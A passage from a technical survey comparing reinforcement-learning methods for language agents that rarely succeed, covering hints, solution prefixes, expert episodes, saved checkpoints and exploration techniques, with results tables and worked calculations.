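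This works only if the positions the model reaches by itself resemble the one at the end of the prefix. Qu and colleagues think the model's habit of restating and checking earlier work makes them more similar. When the model reworks part of the prefix in its own words, it writes text it might also have written without the prefix, and the reward reinforces that text too.

They tested this with a new instruction to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the prefix. The model then solved more problems with the prefix but fewer without it. On a sample problem, a model trained with the original instruction used ideas from the prefix when it later worked on the bare problem, while a model trained with the new instruction took an unrelated approach. The new instruction may have changed other things about the attempts, but the result fits the explanation well.

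An agent acting in an environment has less freedom to revisit earlier steps than a model solving a mathematics problem. When it starts from a half-finished task, it can reread a file that someone else has edited, but it does not practise finding and making that edit. Training on half-finished tasks may therefore transfer less well to full tasks in agent settings than in mathematics.

### Hints that adapt to the model

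A fixed prefix can reveal too much at one stage of training and too little at another. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model reads the reference solution and writes its own hints, which outline the procedure. Training uses a hint only when every attempt at a problem fails. If the attempts keep failing, the hints become more detailed, up to a third level.

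Hints worked best when they came from the current model. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,500 problems that had never been solved in an earlier run. Hints that the model rewrote at every step beat a fixed set of ten hints per problem by two points. Without hints, the model's test scores fell as training went on, apparently because it overfitted to the few problems it could solve.

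*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to write the hints. When a group of attempts fails, this hint-writer is given the problem, one of the failed attempts and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The main model tries the problem eight times with each hint. The attempts made with the best hint replace the failed group, and the hint-writer learns from how its four hints compared.

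A hint scores well if it produces mixed groups and if the successes do not depend on it too heavily. Xia and colleagues define a successful attempt's reliance on the hint as

reliance = log(its probability with the hint) − log(its probability without the hint)

and prove that

p ≥ p_hint × e^(−reliance)

where p is the success rate on the bare problem, p_hint is the rate with the hint, and the reliance is an average over successful attempts. If half of the attempts succeed with the hint and the average reliance is 3, the success rate on the bare problem is at least 2.5%. At a reliance of 10, the guaranteed rate is only 0.002%.

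The inequality also implies that if the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts without a hint, any hint that raises its success rate to 50% must have an average reliance of at least 8.5. Rewarding low reliance therefore favours problems that the model can almost solve already. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide the reliance by the length of the attempt, so the guarantee no longer holds for the score they use.

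One problem is to find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. The hint-writer suggested, in 18 words, writing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter, and 13% of attempts with this hint succeeded. A hint-writer trained without the reliance term set up the coordinates and equations in 108 words, and 38% of attempts succeeded. But low reliance does not guarantee a good lesson. For a problem about a trapezoid, the first hint-writer gave the result as "just above 25", when the correct answer is exactly 25.

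Both trials used the same 15,000 training problems, and the table shows average scores on the same six mathematics tests, without hints.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Self-written hints | Trained hint-writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8% | 21.9% | 23.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.8% | 41.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% |

The gains over GRPO are one to three points and took much more computing time. On the Qwen model, training with self-written hints took 2.3 times as long as GRPO. Training with the trained hint-writer took about 2.6 times as long per step on that model and 3.8 times as long on Llama, which failed more often and so needed more hints. Both comparisons held the number of steps fixed, so plain GRPO might have closed some of the gap if given the same computing time. Liao and colleagues also tested a faster version, which chooses the level of hint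 based on the previous pass through the data. It scored 41.9% on the Qwen model and took 1.2 times as long as GRPO.

First successes may not explain all of the gain. With self-written hints, the share of problems that Llama never solved during training fell from 40.2% to 30.0%. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, that share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%, but the model's average score still rose by 1.3 points.

### Correcting for the missing hint

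In the methods above, the model writes its attempt with the hint in view, and the update makes that attempt more likely when the hint is present. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, change the update so that it applies to the bare problem. They weight each token by

w = (its probability now, without the hint) / (its probability when written, with the hint)

This is the same kind of ratio that corrects for old episodes in replay. It removes most of the weight from successes that copy the hint and little from those the model could have written without it.

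Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for whole attempts, the correction multiplies the weight of successes by p/q on average and the weight of failures by (1 − p)/(1 − q), where p is the success rate without the hint and q is the rate with it. If p is 0.5% and q is 50%, the correction cuts the average weight of a success to a hundredth and about doubles that of a failure.

With the hint, half of the attempts succeed, but each success has a weight of 0.01, so together they contribute the same 0.5% as without the hint. An exact correction therefore replaces rare large updates with frequent small ones, which makes learning steadier but leaves the average update just as weak. The training method corrects one token at a time, so it follows this calculation only roughly.

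Agrawal and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 using solution prefixes as hints, and ran their own version of Qu and colleagues' method for comparison. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 595 problems that it had failed 64 times each, and the smaller models trained on a set chosen for them in the same way. The table gives success rates for a single attempt without a hint.

| Model size and problems | GRPO | Prefixes, uncorrected | Prefixes, corrected |
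|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, new problems | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| 7 billion, hard training problems | 1.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 3 billion, new problems | 23.5% | 24.0% | 25.2% |
| 3 billion, hard training problems | 1.0% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 1.5 billion, new problems | 17.6% | 17.9% | 19.4% |
| 1.5 billion, hard training problems | 1.8% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The corrected method scored highest on new problems at every model size. As the calculation above would predict, the uncorrected method did better on the hard problems themselves, where the correction removed nearly all of the benefit for the three-billion-parameter model. A developer who needs an agent to master particular hard tasks may therefore be better off without the correction, at least at first.

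The results for the two smaller models come from single runs, so differences of about a point are uncertain. Two other uncorrected methods scored below plain GRPO on some of the smaller models, which suggests that small models have more trouble carrying over what they learn with a hint.

The weighting matters. When Liao and colleagues trained on the bare problem with attempts written under a hint, but without the weighting, average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 59.2% when they kept the hint in the update.

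### Expert episodes from a different agent

A more direct way to help is to put a complete expert solution into the agent's training batch. Liao and colleagues tested one such method, LUFFY, which replaces one attempt in each group with a correct solution from a stronger model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 41.7% with LUFFY, compared with 41.1% with GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 14.7% with LUFFY, which was lower than its score before training.

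Experts and learners can differ even more when they operate a computer. In *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train UI-Tars-1.5, the desktop agent that Lu and colleagues used, on 115 successful episodes from Agent S2. Agent S2 divides the work among a planner, an executor and a component that locates things on the screen, while UI-Tars does all of it with a single model. Agent S2's episodes contain messages between its components and some commands that UI-Tars does not have.

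Converting the episodes into the right format only partly solved the problem. Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities UI-Tars gave to the tokens in an episode with those it gave to the tokens in its own attempts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, was 0.20 for the original expert episodes and still 0.17 after conversion.

Their method, BEPA, has the agent produce its own version of the expert's success:

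1. Another model, GPT-4o, summarises each expert episode as a short plan.
2. UI-Tars attempts the task with the plan in its prompt. It succeeded on 88 of the 115 tasks, and these episodes fill a buffer.
3. During training, the agent attempts each task without the plan, and ARPO's replay rule brings in the stored success when all eight attempts fail.
4. When the agent succeeds without the plan, its new episode replaces the stored one.

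This buffer contains successes before training begins, unlike ARPO's. In the fourth step, episodes made without a plan gradually replace those made with one. On 19 tasks where this replacement happened, the divergence fell to 0.04.

Wang and colleagues trained on 128 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, and held out the other 241.

| Training | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | All tasks |
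|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 5.7% | 22.9% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 5.3% | 23.6% |
| Imitation of converted expert episodes | 47.8% | 1.7% | 17.7% |
| GRPO with converted expert episodes | 66.5% | 1.3% | 23.9% |
| BEPA | 73.2% | 10.3% | 32.1% |

Putting converted expert episodes into failed groups improved performance on the training tasks but hurt it on held-out tasks, so the agent had probably learned particular sequences of actions. Wang and colleagues note that pop-ups and changing web pages make such sequences unreliable. BEPA improved both scores. Without its fourth step, which updates the buffer, the held-out score was 5.1%, so that step was important for new tasks.

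After BEPA, the agent completed about 34 more tasks than before training, 23 of which it had trained on. Wang and colleagues had deliberately chosen 128 training tasks, 120 of which at least one of Agent S2 and UI-Tars could already complete. Only 30 of the held-out tasks were within reach of either agent. The held-out scores were therefore low both because those tasks were much harder and because transfer was limited.

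UI-Tars had failed 54 tasks in all five attempts but had completed them with a plan. In a fresh test, even the untrained agent completed 18.5% of these tasks. It completed 35.2% after training with BEPA and 11.1% after plain GRPO.

### Starting close to the goal

A developer can start the agent near the end of a solution instead of showing it the solution. The agent practises the last few steps, then starts progressively earlier until it can do the whole task. Salimans and Chen used this method in 2018 to train an agent on Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration, and Go-Explore later used it to turn stored routes into policies.

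In the 50-step task where the agent gets each step right with probability 0.9, it succeeds 0.5% of the time when it starts from the beginning. Starting 10 steps before the goal raises its success rate to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and raises the share of groups of eight attempts that contain both successes and failures from 4% to 97%. Each attempt also takes 10 steps instead of 50.

Suppose practice raises the agent's reliability on those last 10 steps to 0.99 per step. If it then starts 20 steps from the goal, its success rate is 0.9¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰, or about 32%. The table shows the success rate at the start of each stage, assuming every stage goes equally well.

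| Steps from the goal | Steps already practised | Success rate before practice at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 35% |
| 20 | 10 | 32% |
| 30 | 20 | 29% |
| 40 | 30 | 26% |
| 50 | 40 | 23% |

The agent never has to learn from a success rate of 0.5%. But the calculation assumes that practice from the expert's situations also makes the agent reliable in those it reaches by itself. If the agent's own first 40 steps leave a program in a different state than the expert's would, practice on the last 10 may be less useful.

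*FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) trains simulated robots in two stages on 14 tasks, such as stacking cubes, inserting a peg into a hole and putting an apple in a bowl. The robot receives a reward only for success and has a single demonstration of each task. In the first stage, it starts near the end of the demonstration, and the starting point moves back four steps after the robot has succeeded in ten recent episodes from there. In the second stage, it practises from new starting positions, with extra practice on those close to the demonstration's.

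With 1,024 simulations running in parallel, average success over the 14 tasks came close to 100% within an hour. None of the three other methods tested reached that level in that time with one demonstration. The robot did nearly as well when the demonstration contained only the situations, not the actions, so most of the help came from the starting points.

When fewer simulations ran at once, the second stage was harder than the first. With only 16 simulations and new starting positions sampled uniformly from all possible positions, the robot never learned to stack cubes. Favouring positions near the demonstration helped considerably.

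The learning algorithm also mattered. When Choi and colleagues replaced theirs with PPO, training failed completely. Their algorithm trains on stored experience many times, which neither PPO nor standard GRPO does, so the robot results may not carry over to language agents without changes.

### Saved checkpoints for phone and computer agents

To start an agent partway through a computer task, a developer has to recreate the computer's state at that point. Repeating all the earlier actions each time is slow and can fail if a page loads late. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, instead save a checkpoint of the files and the memory of the running programs, including the browser. Any number of attempts can start from this checkpoint.

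| Environment | Restoring a checkpoint | Repeating 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| MobileGym, simulated phone tasks | 3.0 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| CUA-Gym-Hub, computer tasks | 3.2 seconds | 11.3 seconds |

This saves about 100 seconds of machine time on the phone tasks and 65 seconds on the computer tasks for eight attempts from the same point.

For their four-billion-parameter agent, Chai and colleagues took checkpoints from successful episodes by stronger models, using Qwen3.8-Max for the phone and GPT-6 Astra for the computer. They kept the checkpoints at which the agent seemed unsure what to do, measured by the fraction of pairs among its eight proposed actions that differed. A five-to-three split between two actions was enough to keep a checkpoint, but a six-to-two split was not.

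The first stage of training covered single actions at these points. The agent earned a reward if its action matched the expert's. In the second stage, the training depended on how often the agent completed a task from the beginning:

- Below 25%, it continued to practise single actions.
- Between 25% and 75%, it started from the last saved point and worked to the end of the task. The starting point moved back as it improved.
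- Above 75%, it practised the whole task, with only two attempts at a time.

The table gives average success rates from the beginning of each task, without checkpoints or expert actions.

| Training | Phone, training tasks | Phone, new tasks | Computer, training tasks | Computer, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.8% | 52.8% | 47.1% |
| GRPO on whole episodes | 56.3% | 47.7% | 61.9% | 45.8% |
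| Imitation of the expert episodes | 81.9% | 48.2% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Both stages with checkpoints | 63.9% | 50.2% | 70.0% | 57.9% |

The full method also used 56% to 61% fewer environment steps than GRPO. On new tasks, it solved about three more of the 128 phone tasks and about seven more of the 60 computer tasks than GRPO did. Imitation did far better than any other method on the phone tasks used for training, but most of that advantage disappeared on new ones.

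This trial provides little evidence about agents that almost never succeed, because its agent could already complete about half of the tasks. On the tasks it found hardest, the agent practised single actions instead of starting near the goal and working to the end. The calculation for the 50-step task suggests that starting near the goal could help most on those tasks. The reward for single actions was also crude. It counted any two typing actions as a match, so the agent could earn full credit for typing the wrong text.

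Restoring a checkpoint does not fully recreate the environment. Chai and colleagues close network connections and let the programs open new ones. They check that the screen and the task's score are the same as before the save, but acknowledge that the restored environment could still behave differently later, especially if it depends on outside services.

### When there is no complete solution

Hints require the least from the environment because nothing has to be restored. They also may not need a complete expert episode. For the dask bug, a developer could use the project's eventual fix to write a hint telling the agent that the shared helper function must skip empty blocks. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using tool results or intermediate goals as hints for agents, but their trials cover only mathematics.

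Someone or something must complete the task before there are expert episodes or checkpoints to use. In Wang and colleagues' trial, neither the expert nor the starting agent could complete 219 of the 369 tasks. Saved states can help collect more expert episodes. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns a computer agent to an earlier saved state after a mistake and lets it retry with feedback, which keeps the good part of the episode.

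Hints can also fail when a complete solution is available. Even after training with prefixes, Qu and colleagues' model solved fewer than half of its hard training problems when given 16 unaided attempts at each. The researchers expect that some harder problems require knowledge the model lacks, and that a model may have to train on the solutions themselves to acquire it.

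## Training trials that make language agents explore

Hints and saved checkpoints help only if somebody has a solution to build them from. Without one, the agent has to reach its first success by varying what it tries, and the usual way to make a language model's output more varied is to raise the sampling temperature. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, and the sampler divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a 1% chance at a temperature of 1, that token has about a 9% chance at a temperature of 2.

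Raising the temperature makes every token more random, including the ones that should stay fixed. Suppose a command is 20 tokens long and, at temperature 1, each token has one wrong alternative with a 1% chance. The agent writes the whole command correctly 82% of the time at temperature 1, but only 15% at temperature 2.

### Varied wording and varied plans

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measured the effect of temperature on untrained agents playing TextWorld, a text game about finding ingredients and following recipes. Llama-3.1 8B scored 39% at a temperature of 0, 14% at 1 and 0% at 1.5. A 22-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 60% at a temperature of 0 to 6% at 1. Higher temperatures produced more invalid or incoherent commands.

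Gurjar and colleagues got better results by varying whole actions. When the agent chose to explore, it listed 20 candidate actions, and their program removed any it had already tried in the same situation. The program then favoured the candidates the model wrote most confidently. This raised the Llama model's score to 45%. Choosing at random from the same lists did much worse than not exploring at all, so a varied list was not enough without a way to judge which actions made sense.

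Raising the temperature did help in a simpler problem, where the model had to find the best of five buttons that paid off at different rates. At temperatures up to 1, in at least 85% of runs, the model never pressed the best button during the second half. At 1.5, it pressed the best button at least once in the second half of every run. Naming a button takes hardly any text, so a random change of token is a new action. In longer commands, most tokens only carry out a decision the model has already made.

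Some methods apply randomness more selectively. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) varies only the first token of a response, choosing with equal probability among the model's most probable options. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains the model to set its own temperature from the context, and reports better reasoning and steadier training than with fixed temperatures. Temperature can therefore help when the sampler applies it in the right places, although both results concern reasoning rather than long agent tasks.

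### Strategy-Guided Exploration

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, make the agent vary its plan while keeping its actions fairly predictable. They published the method in March 2026. It changes how the agent collects episodes for GRPO:

1. Before each action, the agent writes a short strategy describing what to do next.
2. It samples the strategy at a high temperature, usually 1.2, and everything after the strategy at a lower one, usually 0.7. The episodes in a group therefore tend to follow different strategies.
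3. In some episodes, the prompt also contains strategies from an earlier attempt at the same task. If that attempt failed, the agent has to write a strategy that avoids its flaws. If it succeeded, the agent writes a new strategy inspired by it.

During training in the coding environment, the agent had a 25% chance of seeing a failed strategy and about a 10% chance of seeing a successful one. It saw neither in tests after training.

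One phone task shows the difference between varying an action and varying a plan. The agent had to change a new note's file type from .md to .txt, which required opening a drop-down menu. In 16 ordinary samples, it tapped slightly different points on the file name's ending. In 16 samples with strategies, it tapped several different controls, including the menu.

Szot and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of four environments. The table gives each method's average success rate over three runs on tasks left out of training.

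| Environment | What the agent does | Before training | GRPO | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Writes a Python program and can correct it once | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| AndroidWorld | Operates phone apps from screenshots | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Language Rearrangement | Moves objects around simulated homes | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| AppWorld | Writes code that controls simulated apps | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

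The agents trained with plain GRPO also wrote a strategy before each action, so the gains came from the two temperatures and the use of past strategies. Some test sets were small. On AndroidWorld, for example, the gain over GRPO amounts to between four and five of 30 tasks.

### How far the coding result shows discovery

Given 2,048 attempts at each of the 606 hard programming problems used for training, the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved 69% of them at least once. After training, the agent's average success rate was 73% with Szot and colleagues' method and 64% with the best rival method. An agent's average success rate cannot be higher than the share of problems it can solve, so the agent trained with Szot and colleagues' method must have solved at least about 24 problems (4% of the 606) that the starting model failed in all 2,048 attempts.

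A model that fails a problem 2,048 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.15%. Training also gave the agent many chances to succeed by luck, since 1,000 updates of 1,024 episodes each provide about 1,700 attempts at each problem. If the starting model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts on average, it would have about a 29% chance of solving it at least once in 1,700 attempts, even if it never improved.

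The comparison with GRPO is more informative because both methods collected the same number of episodes per update. GRPO made the agent more reliable, but the agent's pass@k ended close to the starting model's highest level. Strategy-Guided Exploration exceeded that level in all four environments. This is good evidence that the method finds successes that a similar amount of ordinary training misses, though the comparison cannot show that they were impossible for the starting model.

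Some of the gain may come from extra information rather than more varied plans. After a failed program, the agent could see the old strategy and the output of the failed tests, so the new attempt partly continued the old one. Szot and colleagues tested the parts of the method on 144 problems that the four-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times, using an eight-billion-parameter model for training. Removing either the two temperatures or the past strategies reduced success, and failed strategies helped more than successful ones.

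Coding episodes lasted only two actions, so the clearest evidence of discovery comes from a short task. The method also needs a capable starting model. A 600-million-parameter version stayed close to zero success with or without the method.

### Different approaches in the training data

A developer can also collect a variety of strategies before reinforcement learning begins. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct propose several approaches to a programming problem and then write one solution for each approach. In one version, the model listed approaches with estimated probabilities. In the other, it created a tree of possible decisions and chose different paths through it.

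Gurung and colleagues used 1,833 problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four ordinary answers per problem, the model solved 42 problems, or 60 at a higher temperature. With four answers based on different paths through the tree, it solved 155. They estimate that the model would need about 26 ordinary answers per problem at the higher temperature to solve as many.

They then fine-tuned the model on the correct answers and continued with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of hard problems from two other benchmarks that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

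| Answers used for fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Four ordinary answers per problem | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| Four answers from a tree of approaches | 15.5% | 18.0% |
| Four answers from a list of approaches | 17.5% | 16.0% |

Fine-tuning on 64 high-temperature answers per problem reached only 7.9%. The advantage of training on varied approaches was less durable with another model, Nemotron3 Nano-4B. Reinforcement learning brought the model to a similar level from every starting point, but did so faster after that training.

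Each of these tasks required a single program. An agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know enough at the start to list sensible approaches, because it can observe the facts that distinguish them only after it acts.

### A penalty for seeing nothing new

An agent can also get a signal from whether its actions reveal anything. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, a paper from October 2026, subtract a small amount of reward whenever an action produces an observation that has already appeared in the same episode:

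step reward = task reward − γ, if the observation is a repeat

The penalty for each repeated observation, γ, is 1/40 of the reward for success. A failed episode with 30 repeated observations loses 0.75 of that reward, and one with 10 loses 0.25. Because failed episodes can receive different rewards, the agent can learn before it has completed a task, as it can with partial credit.

The penalty is meant to discourage loops. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, every impossible command produces the message "Nothing happens." The first such message in an episode carries no penalty because it is new, so the agent is not discouraged from testing an uncertain action once. Each later one incurs the penalty, even if the agent tried a different command.

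This design partly addresses the main objection to rewarding novelty, which is that an agent can find endless new things unrelated to its task. An agent given a bonus could keep earning reward by wandering through unfamiliar places, whereas under a penalty it gets at most zero for wandering and can earn more only by completing the task.

Dupty and colleagues tested the penalty by training two PPO agents from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with identical settings, except that only one had the penalty. After 100 updates, they compared the agents on 128 ALFWorld episodes in familiar scenes and 128 in new ones.

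| Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar scenes | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success, new scenes | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Steps with a repeated observation, familiar scenes | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Different locations visited per episode, familiar scenes | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Episodes in which the agent saw the target object, familiar scenes | 76.6% | 87.5% |

The agents differed in exploration before they differed in success, which supports the idea that exploration caused the improvement. By update 50, repeated observations had fallen to 52% of steps with the penalty, compared with 66% without it, but both agents still succeeded in about 21% of training episodes. Each agent was trained only once, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

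After 300 updates, the agent with the penalty succeeded on 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.3% of shopping tasks in WebShop. In a separate test in new ALFWorld scenes, it succeeded on 94.5% of tasks, compared with 82.8% for the GRPO variant GiGPO, a difference of 15 episodes out of 128. SPEAR, the self-imitation method, had reached similar success rates with a model of the same size, so a simple penalty can come close to the results of a much more complicated method.

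The penalty destabilised training at a tenth of the success reward and made no difference at a hundredth. Exact repetition is a poor measure of wasted effort in some environments. A coding agent that edits a file and reruns the tests may see the same error again, even though rerunning them was sensible. On a web page that displays the time, every observation would count as new and the penalty would never apply.

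### Exploration as a trained skill

In *Look Before You Leap*, published in May 2026, Ye, Shi and colleagues train agents to explore without giving them a task. For each environment, they extract a list of checkpoints from the simulator's internal data, including places to visit, objects to find and actions that work. The reward for an exploration episode is

coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints

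An agent that finds 12 of 40 checkpoints earns a reward of 0.3, so exploration episodes give a useful training signal even when the agent cannot yet complete any task.

Ordinary training can make agents worse at exploring. Ye and colleagues let agents explore three environments for up to 100 steps. On average, Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the checkpoints before training and 18.8% after GRPO training on tasks. In one bedroom, an agent trained only on tasks declared at its first step that it was done. An agent that had also trained on exploration took 49 steps, found 87% of the checkpoints and learned that it could carry only one object at a time.

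The full method mixes five task episodes with each exploration episode. The table gives Qwen3-4B's success rates in ALFWorld, in ScienceWorld's science experiments and in the crafting game TextCraft. In the last row, the agent first explores without a task, summarizes what it has learned and then attempts the task with that summary in its prompt.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft |
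|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 5.2% | 34.1% |
| Exploration only | 49.7% | 26.1% | 70.3% |
| Tasks only | 84.6% | 54.9% | 82.2% |
| Tasks and exploration | 90.5% | 55.2% | 85.9% |
| Tasks and exploration, exploring before each task | 92.7% | 56.9% | 89.0% |

The second row is the most relevant to agents that seldom succeed. Training on exploration raised success in ScienceWorld from 5.2% to 26.1% without any reward for completing tasks. That increase would raise the share of groups of eight attempts that contain both successes and failures from about 35% to about 91%. Task training could therefore start with many more groups to learn from, although Ye and colleagues mixed the two kinds of training rather than running one after the other.

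The exploration reward is closely related to the tasks. TextCraft's checkpoints include valid crafting recipes, and ScienceWorld's include operations such as heating and mixing, so finding them gives the agent practice at skills the tasks need, much like earning partial credit. The method also requires access to the simulator's internal data, which a developer would not have for most live websites.

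The ratio of exploration episodes to task episodes also matters. On ALFWorld, training with ten exploration episodes for every task episode gave a success rate of 60.9%, compared with 84.6% from training on tasks alone. The agent spent so much time exploring that it got too little practice at completing tasks.

### Novelty bonuses on language models

Checkpoints identify which discoveries matter. Without them, a novelty bonus needs another measure of what is new, which is hard to define for text because a model can always write a sentence it has never written before. Yang and colleagues point out that a bonus for words to which the model assigned low probability can reward incoherent text.

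Researchers have tried several measures of novelty. *ExTra* (2026) represents the meaning of each response as a list of numbers and measures the distance between these lists. *Count Counts* (2025) adapts count-based bonuses developed for games. It excludes irrelevant content, such as Python code in mathematics problems where the model cannot run it, and caps the total bonus to prevent aimless exploration. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists other methods that use Random Network Distillation or the model's internal activations.

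A small bonus can have a large effect in GRPO. Suppose all eight episodes in a group fail and one earns a bonus of 0.1 for novelty. The mean reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the novel failure gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success would get. A smaller bonus would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. When success is rare, most groups contain no success, so novelty would drive most of the training. *Count Counts* reduces this risk by standardising the bonus separately and shrinking it before adding it to the advantage.

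Two trials with agents found no benefit from novelty bonuses. Zhai and colleagues added 0.1 to a search agent's reward when it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other episode in the batch had retrieved. The agent learned to solve fewer previously unsolved questions than one trained only on correct answers. A hardware conflict stopped the run at step 700 of 1,000, so this is weak evidence against the bonus. The starting model's searches were also already varied, so the bonus had little room to help.

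Szot and colleagues tried Random Network Distillation in their coding environment, giving its bonus only to failed episodes. The agent's text became more varied, but the agent did not exceed the starting model's highest pass@k. Different programs can fail in the same way, so new text is a poor measure of new behaviour. When they instead counted how many different sets of tests an agent's programs failed, strategies produced more varied results than GRPO.

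### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices uncertain. It can stop a policy from settling on one behaviour too early, but it does not tell the agent which alternatives are worth trying. One version that Szot and colleagues tested replaces each token's advantage with

advantage + min(0.4 × entropy, |advantage| / 2)

The limit stops the bonus from reversing the advantage's sign. It also makes the bonus zero whenever the advantage is zero, as it is for every token in a group where all the episodes fail. This version can therefore preserve variety on tasks the agent sometimes solves, but it adds no signal on tasks the agent always fails. In the coding environment, it too failed to exceed the starting model's highest pass@k.

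Other versions of the entropy bonus target particular tokens or whole episodes. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a uniform bonus adds noise where the choice does not matter. Its method rewards uncertainty only in the most uncertain tokens after a tool call, where the agent has to interpret a result. Dupty and colleagues describe an earlier method, EPO, that controls entropy across whole episodes and improved results in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. Entropy bonuses can therefore help agents that already have some successes, but the case for using them to find a first success is weak.

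### Branching from uncertain steps

Instead of rewarding uncertainty, a developer can use it to decide where to try alternatives. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, found that a model's next-token entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool returns its result. Search results increased it more than the output of Python programs did. Their method shares the abbreviation ARPO with Lu and colleagues' replay method but works differently:

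1. The agent starts some complete attempts at a question, for example eight of a planned 16.
2. After each tool call, the training program compares the model's entropy with its level at the start of the attempt.
3. If entropy has risen enough, the program copies the attempt so far and lets the agent continue it in several ways.
4. Branching stops when the planned number of attempts is reached. If too few branches appear, the agent makes more complete attempts.

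Branches take fewer steps to produce than complete attempts because they share their early steps. In the 50-step task with a 0.9 chance of getting each step right, 16 complete attempts take 800 steps and have a 7.9% chance of at least one success. Eight complete attempts, each with one extra branch from the midpoint, take 600 steps and have a 7.7% chance. Branching therefore saves a quarter of the steps and barely lowers the chance of success, even when the branch points are chosen no better than at random. A mistake in the shared steps still makes every branch that follows it fail.

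Dong and colleagues compared the method with GRPO on ten mathematics and question-answering benchmarks. Average scores rose from 56.5% to 58.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.1% to 55.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On GAIA, whose questions require web research and other tools, Qwen3-14B rose from 36.9% to 43.7% after training on only 1,000 questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method used about half as many tool calls as GRPO during training. These agents had first learned from tens of thousands of examples, so the trials do not show how branching works when success is rare.

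Results were best when the program gave entropy a moderate weight in deciding where to branch, and got worse when entropy dominated. *APPO* (2026) suggests this is because a model can be uncertain about a token when it has several ways to word the same thought. APPO therefore combines entropy with an estimate of how much the choice of token affects what follows. Branching by entropy also tends to put too many branches on a run of uncertain tool calls in one episode. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) limits branching in such runs and outperformed seven other training methods across 14 benchmarks.

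Branching is easy for a search agent because the program only has to copy the text so far. A coding or computer-use agent also needs a copy of its environment at each branch. Making that copy may take seconds, and it is impossible for a live service. If every branch fails, every outcome reward is still zero.

### Better exploration or more episodes

A simple alternative to every method in this comparison is to run more ordinary episodes. When success is rare, doubling the number of episodes roughly doubles the number of successes. A method that uses 30% more compute per episode therefore has to raise the success rate by more than 30% to produce more successes with the same total compute.

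| Method | Added cost during training | Added cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-Guided Exploration | A written strategy before every action, and sometimes old strategies in the prompt | A written strategy before every action |
| Penalty for repeated observations | A comparison with earlier observations | None |
| Training on exploration | One episode in six has no task, and each environment needs a list of checkpoints | None, unless the agent explores before each task |
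| Random Network Distillation | Training a small extra network | None |
| Branching | Copying the environment, offset by fewer steps | None |

Gurung and colleagues' data give the clearest comparison. Five calls to the model achieved as much as about 26 ordinary answers, even if proposing the approaches took as much computation as writing a full answer. The penalty for repeated observations also looks worthwhile, because comparing short texts takes almost no computation and the agent's episodes became shorter.

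Exploring before every task is harder to justify. It added only two to three percentage points to the success rates of Ye and colleagues' best Qwen3-4B agent. When a different agent had to rely on the notes from exploration, exploring for only ten steps made its results worse. If the agent can recognise a failure and start again, those steps might be better used for a second attempt.

Running additional ordinary episodes is sometimes enough, as it was for the rare switch of tools in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' game. In Szot and colleagues' coding environment, however, the starting model's pass@k had stopped rising by 2,048 attempts, so doubling the attempts again would probably have solved few more problems.

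## Training trials that learn from failed episodes

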